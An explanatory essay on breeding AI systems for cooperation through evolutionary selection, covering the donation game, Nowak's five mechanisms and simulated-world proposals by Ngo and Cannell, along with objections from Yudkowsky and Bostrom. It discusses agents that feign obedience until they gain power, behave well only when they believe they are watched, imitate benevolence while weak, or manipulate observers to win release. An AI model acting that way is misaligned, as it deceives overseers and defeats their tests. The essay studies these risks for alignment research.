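# Selecting AI systems for cooperation, and why evolved systems may fail in new conditions

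## How selection works, and when it favours cooperation

Selecting for cooperation is a proposed way to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. Its supporters would let many AI systems compete under rules that reward cooperative behaviour, copy the systems that do best, and repeat this until most of the population cooperates. The idea comes from biology. Natural selection is competitive, yet cells cooperate in bodies, insects in colonies, and humans with strangers.

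Selecting AI systems for cooperation would work only if someone could arrange a competition that cooperative systems win, and if the winners stayed cooperative in other settings. It also matters whom they cooperate with, because AI systems that treat one another well might still treat people badly.

Much of the doubt about the proposal comes from writers on Friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI designed to benefit humans and to keep that goal as it improves itself. Yudkowsky, an AI risk theorist, thinks designers should build in the goal from the start, but should also expect their designs to contain mistakes and the system to keep changing.

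### What selection needs

Selection is the process in which variants become more common because they copy themselves, or are copied, more often than their rivals. It needs variation, heredity and differences in how often variants are copied. It does not need genes or living things. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the claim that people have already created all the ingredients in digital systems.

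Variation means that the candidates differ. Two AI models may differ in their weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds), their instructions, or the tools they can use. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that every new model adds to this variation, whether or not its makers intend it.

Heredity means that copies resemble their originals, which is easy to achieve in software. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) imagines AI devices that pass down the generations alongside human families, and whose reproduction requires only moving the algorithms from the parents' devices to those given to their offspring. A copied file is normally exact, whereas an animal passes on a shuffled half of its genes. New variation in software therefore has to come from other sources, such as retraining, editing,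 or random changes introduced by an experimenter.

How much a candidate is copied depends on whatever determines which candidates survive. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), which models AI development as an evolutionary process, treats the evaluations developers use to choose among candidate models or agents as the counterpart of reproductive success in biology. Fitness is the number of copies a variant leaves relative to its rivals, and in an artificial setting it is the score used to decide what to copy. Copying also includes imitation. *Transforming the Dilemma* (Taylor and Nowak, 2007) treats a strategy as reproducing when others learn it, so a firm that adopts a competitor's successful agent design has reproduced that design in this sense.

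Fitness is relative, so a variant that does well in absolute terms can still disappear if its rivals do slightly better. This is the basic reason cooperation is hard to sustain under selection.

### The donation game

Cooperation, in evolutionary theory, means paying a cost so that another gains. The simplest model of it is the donation game. Two players meet, and each decides whether to pay a cost c that gives the other a benefit b, where b is larger than c. A cooperator pays and a defector does not. Both quantities are in units of fitness, so a higher payoff means more copies. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player earns:

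| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| Defector | b = 3 | 0 |

Two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing, so everyone does better when all cooperate than when all defect. But whatever the partner does, a player earns one point more by defecting. This makes the donation game a simple case of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between individual and joint interest. Not every costly act of help has this structure. Taylor and Nowak mention the snowdrift game, which is an easier case for cooperation because cooperators and defectors can coexist without any special arrangement.

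The replicator equation turns these payoffs into a forecast. It states that a type grows in proportion to the gap between its own payoff and the population's average. Write x for the share of cooperators, f for a cooperator's average payoff and g for a defector's. The population's average is then xf + (1 − x)g, and subtracting it from f leaves (1 − x)(f − g). So the share of cooperators changes at the rate

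dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f − g).

Now suppose that partners meet at random. Cooperators and defectors alike then find a cooperative partner with probability x, which gives f = bx − c and g = bx. The benefit cancels out of the difference, and what remains is

dx/dt = −c · x(1 − x).

This is negative for any mixture of cooperators and defectors. If c = 1 and 90 per cent of the population starts as cooperators, a cooperator initially earns 1.7 on average and a defector 2.7. The share of cooperators falls to 77 per cent after one unit of time, 55 per cent after two, about 6 per cent after five, and less than 0.1 per cent after ten.

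A larger benefit would not save the cooperators. Defectors receive it at the same rate as everyone else, so raising it to 300 would not change the equation. Selection also lowers the population's average payoff, 2x, from 1.8 at the start to about 0.1 at the fifth unit of time. The statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem says that selection raises average fitness, but Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, explains that it assumes constant selection. In the donation game, a player's fitness depends on how many others cooperate.

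### Five ways to reverse the result

Cooperation does exist in nature, so some of that calculation's assumptions must not always hold. Nowak lists five mechanisms that break them. *Human cooperation* (2013), a later review co-written by Nowak, defines a mechanism as an interaction structure, meaning a pattern in how individuals meet to earn payoffs and how they compete to reproduce. These mechanisms matter beyond biology because the designer of a competition among AIs could set such a pattern on purpose.

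Kinship is the best known. If helper and recipient tend to carry the same gene for helping, the benefit often lands on another copy of that gene. Call the probability of sharing it r, the relatedness. Cooperation spreads when

r > c/b.

Nowak gives a short derivation in the supplement to the review. Suppose a fraction r of each player's meetings are with its own type and the rest are with random partners. The difference f − g then changes from −c to rb − c, so cooperators become more common when rb exceeds c. At b = 3 and c = 1 the threshold for r is one third, so selection favours helping a brother (r = 1/2) but not a cousin (r = 1/8). The theory extends to any correlation between the types of the players who meet, genetic or otherwise. A software breeder could raise r to 1 by pairing each program with a copy of itself.

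Direct reciprocity works without relatedness, provided that the same players meet again. A player with a memory can withhold help from a partner who withheld it before, so defecting today costs something tomorrow. If w is the probability of another round between the same two players, the condition is

w > c/b.

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then repeats its partner's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised from 1979 on. When w = 1/2, a pair plays two rounds on average, and two tit-for-tat players earn 4 each. A permanent defector who meets tit-for-tat earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. When w = 1/5, the defector still earns 3, but two tit-for-tat players earn only 2.5 each, so defecting is more profitable.

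Reputation can do the same job among strangers. One player helps another, third parties take note, and those with a record of helping are more likely to receive help from somebody else. A defector then profits only from partners who do not know its record. With q for the probability of knowing a partner's reputation, it earns b(1 − q) from a population of cooperators, who earn b − c from one another, and the cooperators do better when

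q > c/b.

The algebra is the same as for direct reciprocity, with q in place of w, so Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’*, count four distinct mechanisms instead of Nowak's five. In practice, reputation is harder for players to use than direct reciprocity, because they have to decide, for example, whether refusing to help a known defector is itself a bad act. Nowak and Sigmund (2007), in *How Populations Cohere*, report a calculation by Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa of 4,096 strategies for judging others and acting on the judgement. Only eight of them led to cooperation and could resist replacement, and only under certain conditions.

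On a network, players meet their neighbours and nobody else, and cooperators can hold out in clusters where they mostly help one another. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found that this favours cooperation when

b/c > k,

where k is the average number of neighbours. With a benefit three times the cost, cooperators do well on a ring, where each has two neighbours, and badly on a square grid, where each has four. If everyone is everyone's neighbour, the random-meeting result returns. The players on the network need no memory and no power to recognise each other, so this mechanism would work even for very simple programs.

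The last mechanism is competition between groups. Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, model a population of m groups with at most n members each. Individuals reproduce inside their group according to payoff. A group that outgrows its limit sometimes splits in two, and another group, picked at random, then dies out. In any mixed group the defectors outbreed the cooperators, but groups full of cooperators grow faster and split more often. The advantage between groups outweighs the loss within them when

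b/c > 1 + n/m.

At b = 3 and c = 1, selection favours cooperation in groups of ten only if the population has more than five groups. Migration makes this condition harder to meet. Nowak and Sigmund's version of the rule adds the number of migrants a group accepts in its lifetime to the right-hand side, so with two migrants per group, no number of groups is enough.

These inequalities simplify most real situations. The network and group results hold for weak selection, where the game makes only a small difference to reproduction, and the group result also assumes that groups rarely split. The two reciprocity conditions are minimum requirements, so a population that meets them can still end up full of defectors. Punishment is not on the list, though Nowak grants that it can raise the level of cooperation. Every evolutionary model of punishment up to 2006 relied on one of the other mechanisms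 to get started.

### Evolutionary stability

A population is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers of another type cannot take it over. This holds whenever residents earn more against each other than a newcomer earns against them. In the one-off donation game, a population of defectors is stable because they earn 0 against each other, while a lone cooperator earns −1 against them. A population of cooperators is not stable, because they earn 2 against each other and a lone defector earns 3 against them.

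When the game is repeated, tit-for-tat becomes stable against permanent defection once w exceeds c/b, but permanent defection also remains stable against tit-for-tat, so the outcome depends on where the population starts. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 1/2, tit-for-tat must already make up more than half of the population before it begins to spread. With w = 0.9, about 6 per cent is enough. Taylor and Nowak caution that the definition of stability assumes an infinitely large population, and that in a finite one selection may fail to protect even a stable strategy.

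A strategy is also stable only against particular rivals. Tit-for-tat can resist permanent defectors, but one mistaken defection between two tit-for-tat players sets off a long run of retaliation. Axelrod's tournaments had no such errors. In 1989 Nowak and Sigmund ran a noisy version of the game and let mutation and selection search for strategies. Defectors took over first. A small cluster playing something close to tit-for-tat then displaced them, and was itself displaced by a more forgiving variant that sometimes cooperates even after a defection. By then hardly anyone defected, so the ability to retaliate had no use and was gradually lost through random drift. Most players ended up cooperating unconditionally, which allowed defectors to return.

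The cycle then started again. Most models of cooperation show such oscillations, according to Nowak and Sigmund, who write that cooperation is "never a final state of evolutionary dynamics". But they found one strategy that lasted much longer. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. It recovers from accidents, and it exploits unconditional cooperators, which stops them from spreading and making the population vulnerable to defectors.

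The cycle is a concern for a plan to breed cooperative AI, because the population lost its cooperation through the same process that had produced it, without any outside change. A breeder who stops the copying and keeps the winners as they are would avoid this particular danger, but only as long as nothing else starts to copy and vary them.

### Breeders, ecosystems and the selection context

The model so far doesn't specify who or what does the selecting. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish two kinds of selection. In breeder selection, people choose the criterion and decide which systems to copy, as farmers have done with cattle and wheat. For example, a laboratory might test twenty agents and copy the two most helpful. In ecosystem selection, no one chooses the criterion, and the systems that succeed in an open environment spread. This would happen if agents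 copied themselves from server to server and persisted wherever they found computing power.

Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a reply to that paper, argues that selection does not by itself make AI selfish or dangerous, and that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. The five rules support at least the first claim, since the same cooperators can thrive or die out depending on r, w, q, k or group size. A breeder can set these values, which no one sets in an ecosystem.

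However, breeders may not stay in control. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of the paper by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the institutes behind it, farmers have selected for traits that leave human control over an animal's reproduction intact. Developers of evolvable AI will probably select for cognitive ability, which may erode that control. Rana and Singh find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but hard to use for governance, because it has no measurable thresholds yet.

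Even a breeder in full control can select only on what happens in the tests. The selection context is the range of conditions in which a system was tested during selection or training. Suppose a breeder runs the repeated game without errors, in a population where everyone already cooperates. Some players use tit-for-tat, some cooperate unconditionally, and some play GRIM, which cooperates until the partner's first defection and then always defects. They all make the same moves and get the same score, so further selection in that context cannot favour one strategy over another. In a new setting where a partner defects once by accident, the unconditional cooperators keep cooperating, the tit-for-tat players retaliate, and the GRIM players never cooperate with that partner again.

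Evolutionary stability concerns newcomers who arrive while conditions stay the same. In the example, the same players face new conditions, so checking for evolutionary stability would not have predicted this.

### Cooperation with whom, and for what reason

All the players in the donation game belong to one population, and their payoffs determine who gets copied. Humans who deal with AI systems are outside that population. Suppose an AI gives up c of its payoff to help a person, and the person's gain has no effect on which AIs get copied. The helper is then worse off by c than an AI that does not help, however closely related or clustered the AIs are. Helping humans can spread only if the helper benefits in return. The person might return the favour, other partners might reward the helper for its reputation, or a breeder might count help to humans in the AI's score.

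A competition could therefore produce AIs that cooperate very well with one another but have no tendency to help people. Dan Hendrycks goes further in his textbook, the AI Safety Book, and argues that reciprocity and group selection could lead AIs to favour each other over humans.

Cooperative behaviour also does not require a cooperative motive. Biologists classify cooperation by what sustains it. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity*, a study of reindeer that nurse one another's calves, lists kinship, reciprocity, enforcement, deception, and benefits that arise as a by-product. An animal may therefore cooperate because it is under threat or because a partner has tricked it.

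The replicator equation has no term for why an agent helps, because f and g are the payoffs of acts. One AI agent might help because it gives weight to its partner's welfare, and another because helping has so far been the surest way to get a high score. As long as the two act alike, they leave the same number of copies.

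## Proposals to breed cooperative AIs in simulated worlds

LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk, has a thread called "The Friendly AI Game" in which readers suggest designs for a Friendly AI and other readers look for flaws. One reader suggested breeding one. The idea came from a remark about the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that values only paperclips and turns everything within reach into them. According to the remark, humans think life is precious because millions of years of particular selection pressures gave them a moral sense. The reader asked why nobody applies similar pressures to AIs.

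The plan begins with a simulated environment in which many AI agents compete for resources. An agent that gains access to them may carry out one round of self-improvement. The designers set up the environment so that agents can succeed only by cooperating with others of the same or lower ability. They fill the next environment with copies of the successful agents, and repeat this for many generations. The reader expected this to select for agents that value other intelligences and continue to do so as they modify themselves.

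This plan is breeder selection with two features that the donation game lacks. Agents must cooperate with less able agents, which matters because humans would eventually be the weaker party. Agents also improve themselves. If an upgrade makes an agent less willing to cooperate, the agent does badly in the next environment and leaves no copies, so the plan also selects for dispositions that survive upgrades, but only the kinds of upgrade that occur in the simulation.

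The proposal is weakest where it infers agents' values from their cooperation, since an agent that cares only about resources would cooperate too. Replies in the thread also argued that defining cooperation well enough to release the winners into the real world might be no easier than working out directly what goal a Friendly AI should have. If the designers counted gifts of food, two agents could win by passing the same loaf back and forth all day. A commenter on *Multi-agent safety* (2020), a post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, gives a similar example in which a designer tells simulated agents to jump and keeps those that lose contact with the ground for longest, so the winners are agents that jump off cliffs or climb trees.

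The other problem is that a sufficiently intelligent agent might take control of the game before anyone has decided whether to release the agent. This danger grows as the plan proceeds, because agents gain ability by winning.

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers discussed the values and containment of evolved AI. He wrote that systems that evolved by maximising their own reproduction are not especially likely to defer to other species such as humans. Designers still have some control, because they can select for certain actions to produce systems disposed to act that way. But even good values might not survive when such a system builds its successor. In a crisis, for example, it might have to create a powerful successor too quickly to get the values right.

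Chalmers recommended developing early AIs in virtual worlds, where people could watch them in many environments before giving them access to the real world. He did not think this would contain a superintelligence. A perfectly sealed world would be pointless, because people have to observe it to learn anything. Once they observe it, a system that understood human psychology could behave in whatever way would get it released. He therefore advised keeping as much information about humans as possible out of the virtual world.

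### Training agents to obey

Ngo's series *Shaping safer goals*, which he describes as speculative brainstorming, starts from the prediction that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad abilities of a human, might arise from training many agents together in a rich simulated world. Developers may choose this approach because each agent faces harder problems as its rivals improve. The reward might be something trivial, such as virtual food. To get more of it, the agents might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate and form coalitions, even though developers don't reward those skills directly.

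They could pick up motives in the same way. If amassing resources helped in almost every situation, an agent might come to want resources for their own sake. Ngo imagines giving such an agent a little more training, this time as a chief executive who must not hoard resources. The agent could give up its old goal or conclude that the best way to achieve it is to pretend to obey until it has more power. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it takes only one more inference, while the first requires removing a goal that very long training has reinforced.

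His remedy is to put human instructions into the simulated world during the long early phase, with large rewards for following them. The instructions should often go against what the agents already want, so that only obedience explains the reward. A commenter replied that an agent could still learn to obey because obedience helps it survive and gain resources. Ngo accepted the concern but hoped that timing would make a difference. He compared introducing the new task 20 per cent of the way through training with introducing it after 99 per cent.

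In a later post in the series, Ngo proposes dividing tasks between a planner and a worker. The planner receives detailed instructions for a task that it cannot do alone. The worker earns the same reward but sees only short commands from the planner, so it has to pay attention to what the planner wants. The planner's instructions change even within a single task, and each worker serves many planners, which should stop the worker from learning to serve one fixed goal or one particular planner. Ngo worries that the worker may learn to obey artificial agents in general but still not obey humans, who are very different, so he suggests involving humans directly in a small share of the training.

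Ngo also suggests that humans would probably be more altruistic if they could observe one another's brains, or if their ancestors had often cooperated with many other species. He uses these cases only to support the intuition that the environment matters, and does not think such changes are robust enough to make AGI safe.

ozb, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a world closer to the Friendly AI Game. It contains agents of wildly different intelligence, and nearly every agent can assume that it will eventually meet one much smarter than itself. The rewards favour tit-for-tat with a bias towards cooperation, and several weak agents can gang up to defeat a strong one. The hope is that agents will respect the weak because they want the strong to respect them. That gives an agent a reason to behave well only while it expects to meet a superior or fears a coalition of inferiors.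 An AI that became the most capable system in the real world might expect neither.

### Re-running human evolution, or copying its result

Evolution once produced general intelligence with human values. In *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?*, Thomas Kwa (2022) considers repeating the process in simulation. The plan is aimed at people who doubt that anyone can specify human values and put them into an AI, but who think that something like human evolution would reliably produce values close to ours. The result would be a successor species whose values only partly agree with ours. Kwa put the chance that this is a good idea below 20 per cent. One of his main worries was that the approach would be uncompetitive, because re-running evolution might take far more resources than other ways of building an equally capable AI.

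Simulating all of evolution may also be unnecessary. One forum commenter expects dislike of defection and a version of the golden rule to emerge from repeated games in which everyone can gain. The commenter does not expect ordinary cooperative games to produce respect for weaker forms of life, which matters to humans who expect to be weaker than their AIs. The commenter tentatively suggests making each agent's position uncertain, so that it might be a human in one round and an animal in the next.

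In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), or "LOVE in a simbox", Jacob Cannell shares the admiration for what evolution achieved but rejects evolutionary search as the method. He pointed out in a comment that the Wright brothers watched how birds bank in a turn and copied it, rather than simulating the evolution of birds. Yudkowsky objects to evolved code on safety grounds, whereas Cannell objects to evolutionary search because he thinks reverse engineering is enormously faster.

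Cannell wants to copy the brain's mechanisms for altruism. The agent starts out selfish, seeking what he calls empowerment, roughly the ability to influence its own future. A young agent needs this drive because the world gives it little direct feedback on how well it is doing. As it grows up among others, it learns to predict them, which requires a model of what they want. The designer then has to connect this model to the agent's own goals, so that by adulthood the agent promotes others' values or empowerment.

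Making the connection is hard because nobody knows in advance where in a large network the model of other minds will form. Cannell thinks brains solved this with crude inborn circuits that respond to roughly the same things as the learned ones. Activity in both at the same time can identify the right learned circuit for the inborn one to connect to. This can go wrong in imprinting, as when a gosling attaches itself to the first moving thing it sees. For AI, Cannell suggests training some agents, finding the circuit that represents other agents' interests, and building a trimmed copy of it into the next agents.

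Human judges test these designs in simulated worlds, or simboxes, by watching how agents treat one another and scoring their altruism. The agents never learn that anyone is judging them. In the most elaborate test, the agent that wins a long struggle acquires great powers and must either sacrifice its life to resurrect and empower all the others, or rule forever to their detriment. Conquest alone does not count as failure, because a well-meaning agent might take over to stop a worse one. As a further check, the losers could choose which winner's world to live in.

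Cannell's proposal still involves selection. He describes repeated testing and improvement, and a developer who keeps the designs with the best altruism scores is breeding AIs, even if the designs come from neuroscience instead of random mutation.

### From the sandbox to the world

While Cannell was drafting the post, a critic questioned him about it on the forum. The critic strongly favoured testing before release but did not think it sufficient, because the same initial code might produce a well-behaved AGI in a sandbox and a dangerous one when run with access to the real world.

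Cannell agreed that a test cannot replace a good design. He answered the concern about changed conditions by saying that the simulated scenarios must cover a wide enough range, from simple tests of empathy to complete takeovers. He thought these simulations would be easier in some ways than simulating a nuclear weapon, which requires exact physics, because intelligence and altruism would look much the same in worlds with very different physics.

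The critic asked whether the sandbox would contain real humans. Without them, the tests would be very different from the real world, but including them could be dangerous. Cannell replied that humans might take part early on but were not essential, because the agents would learn to care about many kinds of agent with many kinds of values, and would learn human values after release. The critic doubted that recognising an agent is so simple. An animatronic robot can give people a strong impression of agency, and an AGI that tried to empower such robots would be doing the wrong thing.

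Cannell's account of how minds form supports the critic more than his replies suggest. He expects the environment that supplies an AGI's training data to shape it most, and writes that a design could be completely safe in a proper simbox but completely unsafe if trained on the internet. His cost estimate for the plan also includes one last training run outside the simbox. People would then release a new system that has the tested design but was trained on different experience. A good score in the simbox is evidence about that system only if altruism depends much more on design than on training.

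A reviewer of the post doubted that the simulations could be large enough. A small village might expose many kinds of psychopathy, but only a bigger society would show how an agent treats outsiders. An agent raised in a world with few resources might also be less ambitious than the same design in ours. Cannell replied that large populations of background characters take little compute to simulate, as video games already show. That helps with the worry about size if the characters are realistic enough for an agent to treat them as people.

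### Three agents with the same score

All these plans require someone to infer agents' motives from their behavior. Suppose a breeder runs a simulated world in which each agent plays 100 donation games with its rivals. In each game, a player can give up 1 unit of resources so that the other player gains 3. Every player can retaliate, and all actions are public. The breeder copies agents in proportion to the resources they hold at the end.

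The first agent values a partner's gain at half the weight of its own, so it counts a gift worth 3 to the partner as a gain of 1.5 for giving up 1. The second cares only about itself and helps when a partner, or the partner's allies, could retaliate. The third helps when it believes that whoever decides its future is watching.

In this world all three kinds help every time and finish with 200 units each, so under the replicator equation their shares of the population do not change. If the breeder starts with 5 per cent of the first kind and 95 per cent of the other two combined, the expected mix after a thousand generations is the same, apart from chance fluctuations.

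The outcome therefore depends on which kinds of agent the original design or training tends to produce. Ngo's argument about the chief executive is discouraging, because an agent that already wants to survive needs only one more inference to see that helping is safe, but would need a new goal to care about its partner.

Another comment on *Multi-agent safety* describes how a breeder might select agents that follow instructions because they know that disobedience means death. Once they left the simulation, they would no longer have that fear.

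### Changing the simulated world

Running the simulation longer or adding more rivals of the same kind would not separate the three agents. Harsher retaliation would give the second agent a stronger reason to keep helping.

A more useful change is to introduce partners who cannot retaliate or repay. One forum writer argues that training for cooperation mostly teaches reciprocity, which fails when the other side cannot give anything back, and proposes including creatures as helpless as a turtle. Suppose 10 of the 100 encounters are with such characters, who are in the background and do not compete. The second agent now refuses to help them, so a breeder can identify it by its behaviour. But refusing also saves it 10 units, so a breeder who counts resources will favour it. Starting from equal shares, agents of the second kind would make up about 47 per cent of the population after ten generations.

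The breeder therefore has to record the refusals and deduct, say, 4 units for each at the end of the run. This removes the second agent's advantage, but the third agent behaves well as long as the recording is visible. To catch the third, the breeder must make the encounters with helpless characters look private and record them secretly.

| Simulated world | Values others | Fears retaliation | Behaves when watched |
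|---|---|---|---|
| Every partner can retaliate, all in the open | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Ten helpless partners, only resources count | 170 | 180 | 170 |
| Ten helpless partners, refusals openly recorded | 170 | 140 | 170 |
| Ten helpless partners, refusals secretly recorded | 170 | 140 | 140 |

Only the last world favours the agent that values others, which would grow from a third of the population to about 78 per cent in ten generations. This result depends on the third agent staying fooled. Helping takes 1 point from an agent's score and being recorded not helping takes 4, so the agent scores better by helping once it thinks the chance of being recorded is above one in four. A more suspicious variant, which treats every private moment as a possible test, would help every time and also score 170. Secret tests would therefore preserve suspicious agents along with caring ones.

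Cannell tries to keep his agents from suspecting that they live in a simulation. Their worlds have little technology, with magic in place of machines, and the agents lack the concepts of computing and simulation. He worries more about religion. An agent that believes in an afterlife with rewards and punishments has a selfish reason to be good, which would spoil the test just as a visible camera would. He would prefer worlds without divine judgement, or with a judgement that has little to do with altruism. In the Aztec afterlife, for example, a special paradise was set aside for people who died by lightning or drowning.

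In such a world, the final choice between saving everyone and ruling them would be a good test of the second agent, because nobody could retaliate against the winner. It could also expose an agent of the third kind that didn't know anyone was watching. But an AGI trained on human knowledge after the tests would know about cameras, evaluations and simulations. A design that produces caring adults in a world without these ideas might produce the third kind of agent when its agents learn them. The judges could try to find out which kind of agent they have by reading its thoughts, which Cannell expects to be possible, though perhaps impractical for every important decision.

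None of these changes would show whether an agent that values its partners would also value people. One agent might care about anyone with interests, while another might care only about beings like those it grew up with. If every character in the simulation resembles the agents, both score 170. Varying the characters would help. Bringing in real humans would also help, but it would carry the risk the critic raised. Cannell's agents would live in roughly human bodies and believe themselves to be human. After release, they would have to extend any concern they felt for their companions to actual humans, a species they had never met.

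## The objection from Friendly AI theorists

Cannell's critic doubted one particular plan, but Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a more general objection two decades earlier. In the book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he argued that evolution is an unsafe way to build an AI that has to stay Friendly. He returned to the point in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) and in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He later asked people to link to the chapter instead of the 2001 text, but the older text has the fullest discussion of evolving AIs.

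His subject there is mainly directed evolution, in which people or AIs run a tournament and decide what counts as winning. This is a form of breeder selection. He never numbered his premises, but together the three texts contain four:

1. Selection checks only how a system behaves, and only in the circumstances that the tests include.
2. Side effects that the tests do not penalise survive along with the behaviour that passed.
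3. A system that improves itself will leave the tested circumstances, because it gains abilities and options that no test contained.
4. Each rewrite may alter the system's goal slightly, and these errors accumulate.

If all four premises are true, a breeder cannot rely on the final system to have the goal that the tournament was meant to produce. The conclusion can hold even if some of the premises are false. With perfect copying, a system could still preserve a goal that only looked right in the tests, and copying errors could later ruin a good goal even if the tests were perfect.

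### What a tournament keeps and loses

The main example in the 2001 text is a chess tournament. Someone copies a working AI many times, changes each copy at random, lets the copies play chess and multiplies the winners. Yudkowsky expects the population to lose every feature that does not immediately help it win at chess. Ways of thinking that work only for chess replace those that work for minds in general. Random mutation involves no foresight, so nobody notices in advance that a change will destroy something valuable, and no test measures the loss afterwards. The loss can even look like progress, because the AI no longer spends effort on the missing feature.

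Suppose the original AI checks each of its plans for harm to bystanders. Chess has no bystanders, so a mutant without the check saves a little computing time and leaves 1 per cent more copies per generation than the others. If one AI in 1,000 starts with this mutation, mutants make up half the population after about 700 generations, and the breeder sees only a slow improvement at chess.

Selection can also produce unwanted features. An evolved program usually does what its makers asked in the conditions they tested, but according to *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* it "may also do something else on the side". Biologists who selected flour beetles for small populations were similarly surprised.

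Yudkowsky quotes Douglas Lenat's account of Eurisko, an early program that invented its own rules of thumb and scored the worth of each, up to 999. One new rule quickly rose almost to the maximum, and Lenat's team could not see why. They eventually found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. To prevent this, Lenat had to add a small piece of code that the rest of the program could not modify. Eurisko searched more intelligently than blind mutation does, so the problem is not limited to evolution. Yudkowsky also imagines an AI trained to make humans smile, which might end up with a goal that it could satisfy by filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

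A breeder can't tell from this how common such side effects are. That depends on what the tests cover and on whether a feature they don't cover puts the system at a disadvantage.

### A million changes in a row

Gaps in the tests would matter less if the AI stayed in the conditions the tests covered. But Yudkowsky was writing about AIs that improve themselves, perhaps far beyond human ability, and he doubted that any self-contained test could be as varied as the real world. Humans who use contraception are a familiar example of evolved creatures living in conditions they did not evolve in.

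Self-improvement also means changing the AI, and a change may damage its goal. How likely this is depends on how the AI chooses its changes. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) use Gandhi as an example. He would probably refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people killed. An AI with a good goal would likewise reject a rewrite that it expected to spoil the goal. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008) also expects forward-looking systems to recognise that some changes would stop them from meeting their goals.

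This protection works only if the AI can predict what a rewrite will do. In a blind tournament nobody makes that prediction, because the mutation happens before the tests. Yudkowsky therefore gives directed evolution as an example of self-modification that keeps no fixed target. He includes it in a list of ways to wipe out humanity, which he considers easier than building a Friendly AI.

An AI might have to make a million code changes in a row without any of them causing a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and colleagues think this may be possible for a designed AI. Computer chips execute code almost deterministically, so designers might be able to give strong guarantees about what an AI is trying to do, even though they cannot prove that its plans will succeed.

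A short calculation explains why they want guarantees. If each rewrite damages the goal with probability d, and nothing ever undoes the damage, the goal is still intact after n rewrites with probability

(1 − d)ⁿ.

If each rewrite has a 1 per cent chance of damaging the goal, the goal has a 90 per cent chance of surviving 10 rewrites, about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100, and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500. For an even chance of surviving a million rewrites, the chance of damage per rewrite, d, could be no higher than about 1 in 1.4 million, and for a 99 per cent chance, no higher than about 1 in 100 million.

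The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the formula assumes that the risk never changes. An AI that became better at predicting the effects of its rewrites might make each one safer than the last. If the risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a twentieth with every rewrite, the chance that the goal stayed intact would level off at about 82 per cent. A designed AI that understood itself might improve in this way, but there is no reason to expect the same from blind mutation.

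### Whether evolved AIs would put reproduction first

Yudkowsky and colleagues add a more specific reason to distrust evolved AIs. Drawing on a 2004 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they argue that evolutionary pressure would favour values that maximise reproduction, so these AIs would prefer to spend resources on reproducing rather than on supporting humans. Such AIs might also imitate benevolence while they were weak, since they could not pursue their goals if people destroyed them.

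Even a small difference in generosity would matter. Suppose one kind of AI puts everything into copying itself and doubles in number each round, while another gives 5 per cent of its resources to humans and multiplies by 1.9. If the two kinds start in equal numbers, the generous kind makes up about 7 per cent of the population after 50 rounds.

In 2001, however, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that evolution automatically gives an AI a desire to survive or reproduce. The chess AIs would develop an instinct for protecting pawns, which are in danger in every game, but not for protecting their own memory, which is never in danger. Even an AI that began with an explicit desire to reproduce would lose it. Because only winners are copied, any set of goals would reduce to the simplest one that works, winning at chess.

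Both claims can be true. In an ecosystem, AIs that want more copies of themselves will work to get them, but in a breeder's tournament an AI only has to win, whether or not it wants to be copied.

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich draw a similar distinction in *The Selfish Machine*. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it, and they compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders might select for docility, obedience and non-aggression. They therefore doubt that evolving AIs must acquire the selfish drives typical of evolved animals. This is a good answer to the argument about reproduction, at least while the breeder stays in control. It does not solve the problem in the chess example, where the breeder gets an AI with neither selfish drives nor concern for anyone.

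### Bostrom on evolutionary selection

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom returned to evolution as a possible answer to the value-loading problem, which is how to get an AI to pursue its makers' goals. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group post that summarises the chapter, gives the case in favour, which is that humans evolved to have values that are desirable to humans, so it might not be too hard to select digital agents with desirable values.

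Bostrom warns that a powerful search may find a solution that meets the formal criterion but not the intention behind it, as when two agents in the Friendly AI Game pass a loaf back and forth. The problem arises whether the breeder wants human-like values, perfect morality or perfect obedience. Even very broad tests would not be enough if the judges measured the wrong thing.

He also worries that the candidates could suffer. Natural selection has involved an enormous amount of suffering, and a simulation detailed enough to evolve human-like minds might contain minds that suffer too. Thousands of generations of losers could be harmed even if the final winner were perfectly benevolent. Bostrom calls such harm "mind crime" and thinks it is especially hard to avoid when people use evolution to produce human-like intelligence. Of the breeding plans, re-running human evolution, which Kwa considered,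 is the most exposed to this objection.

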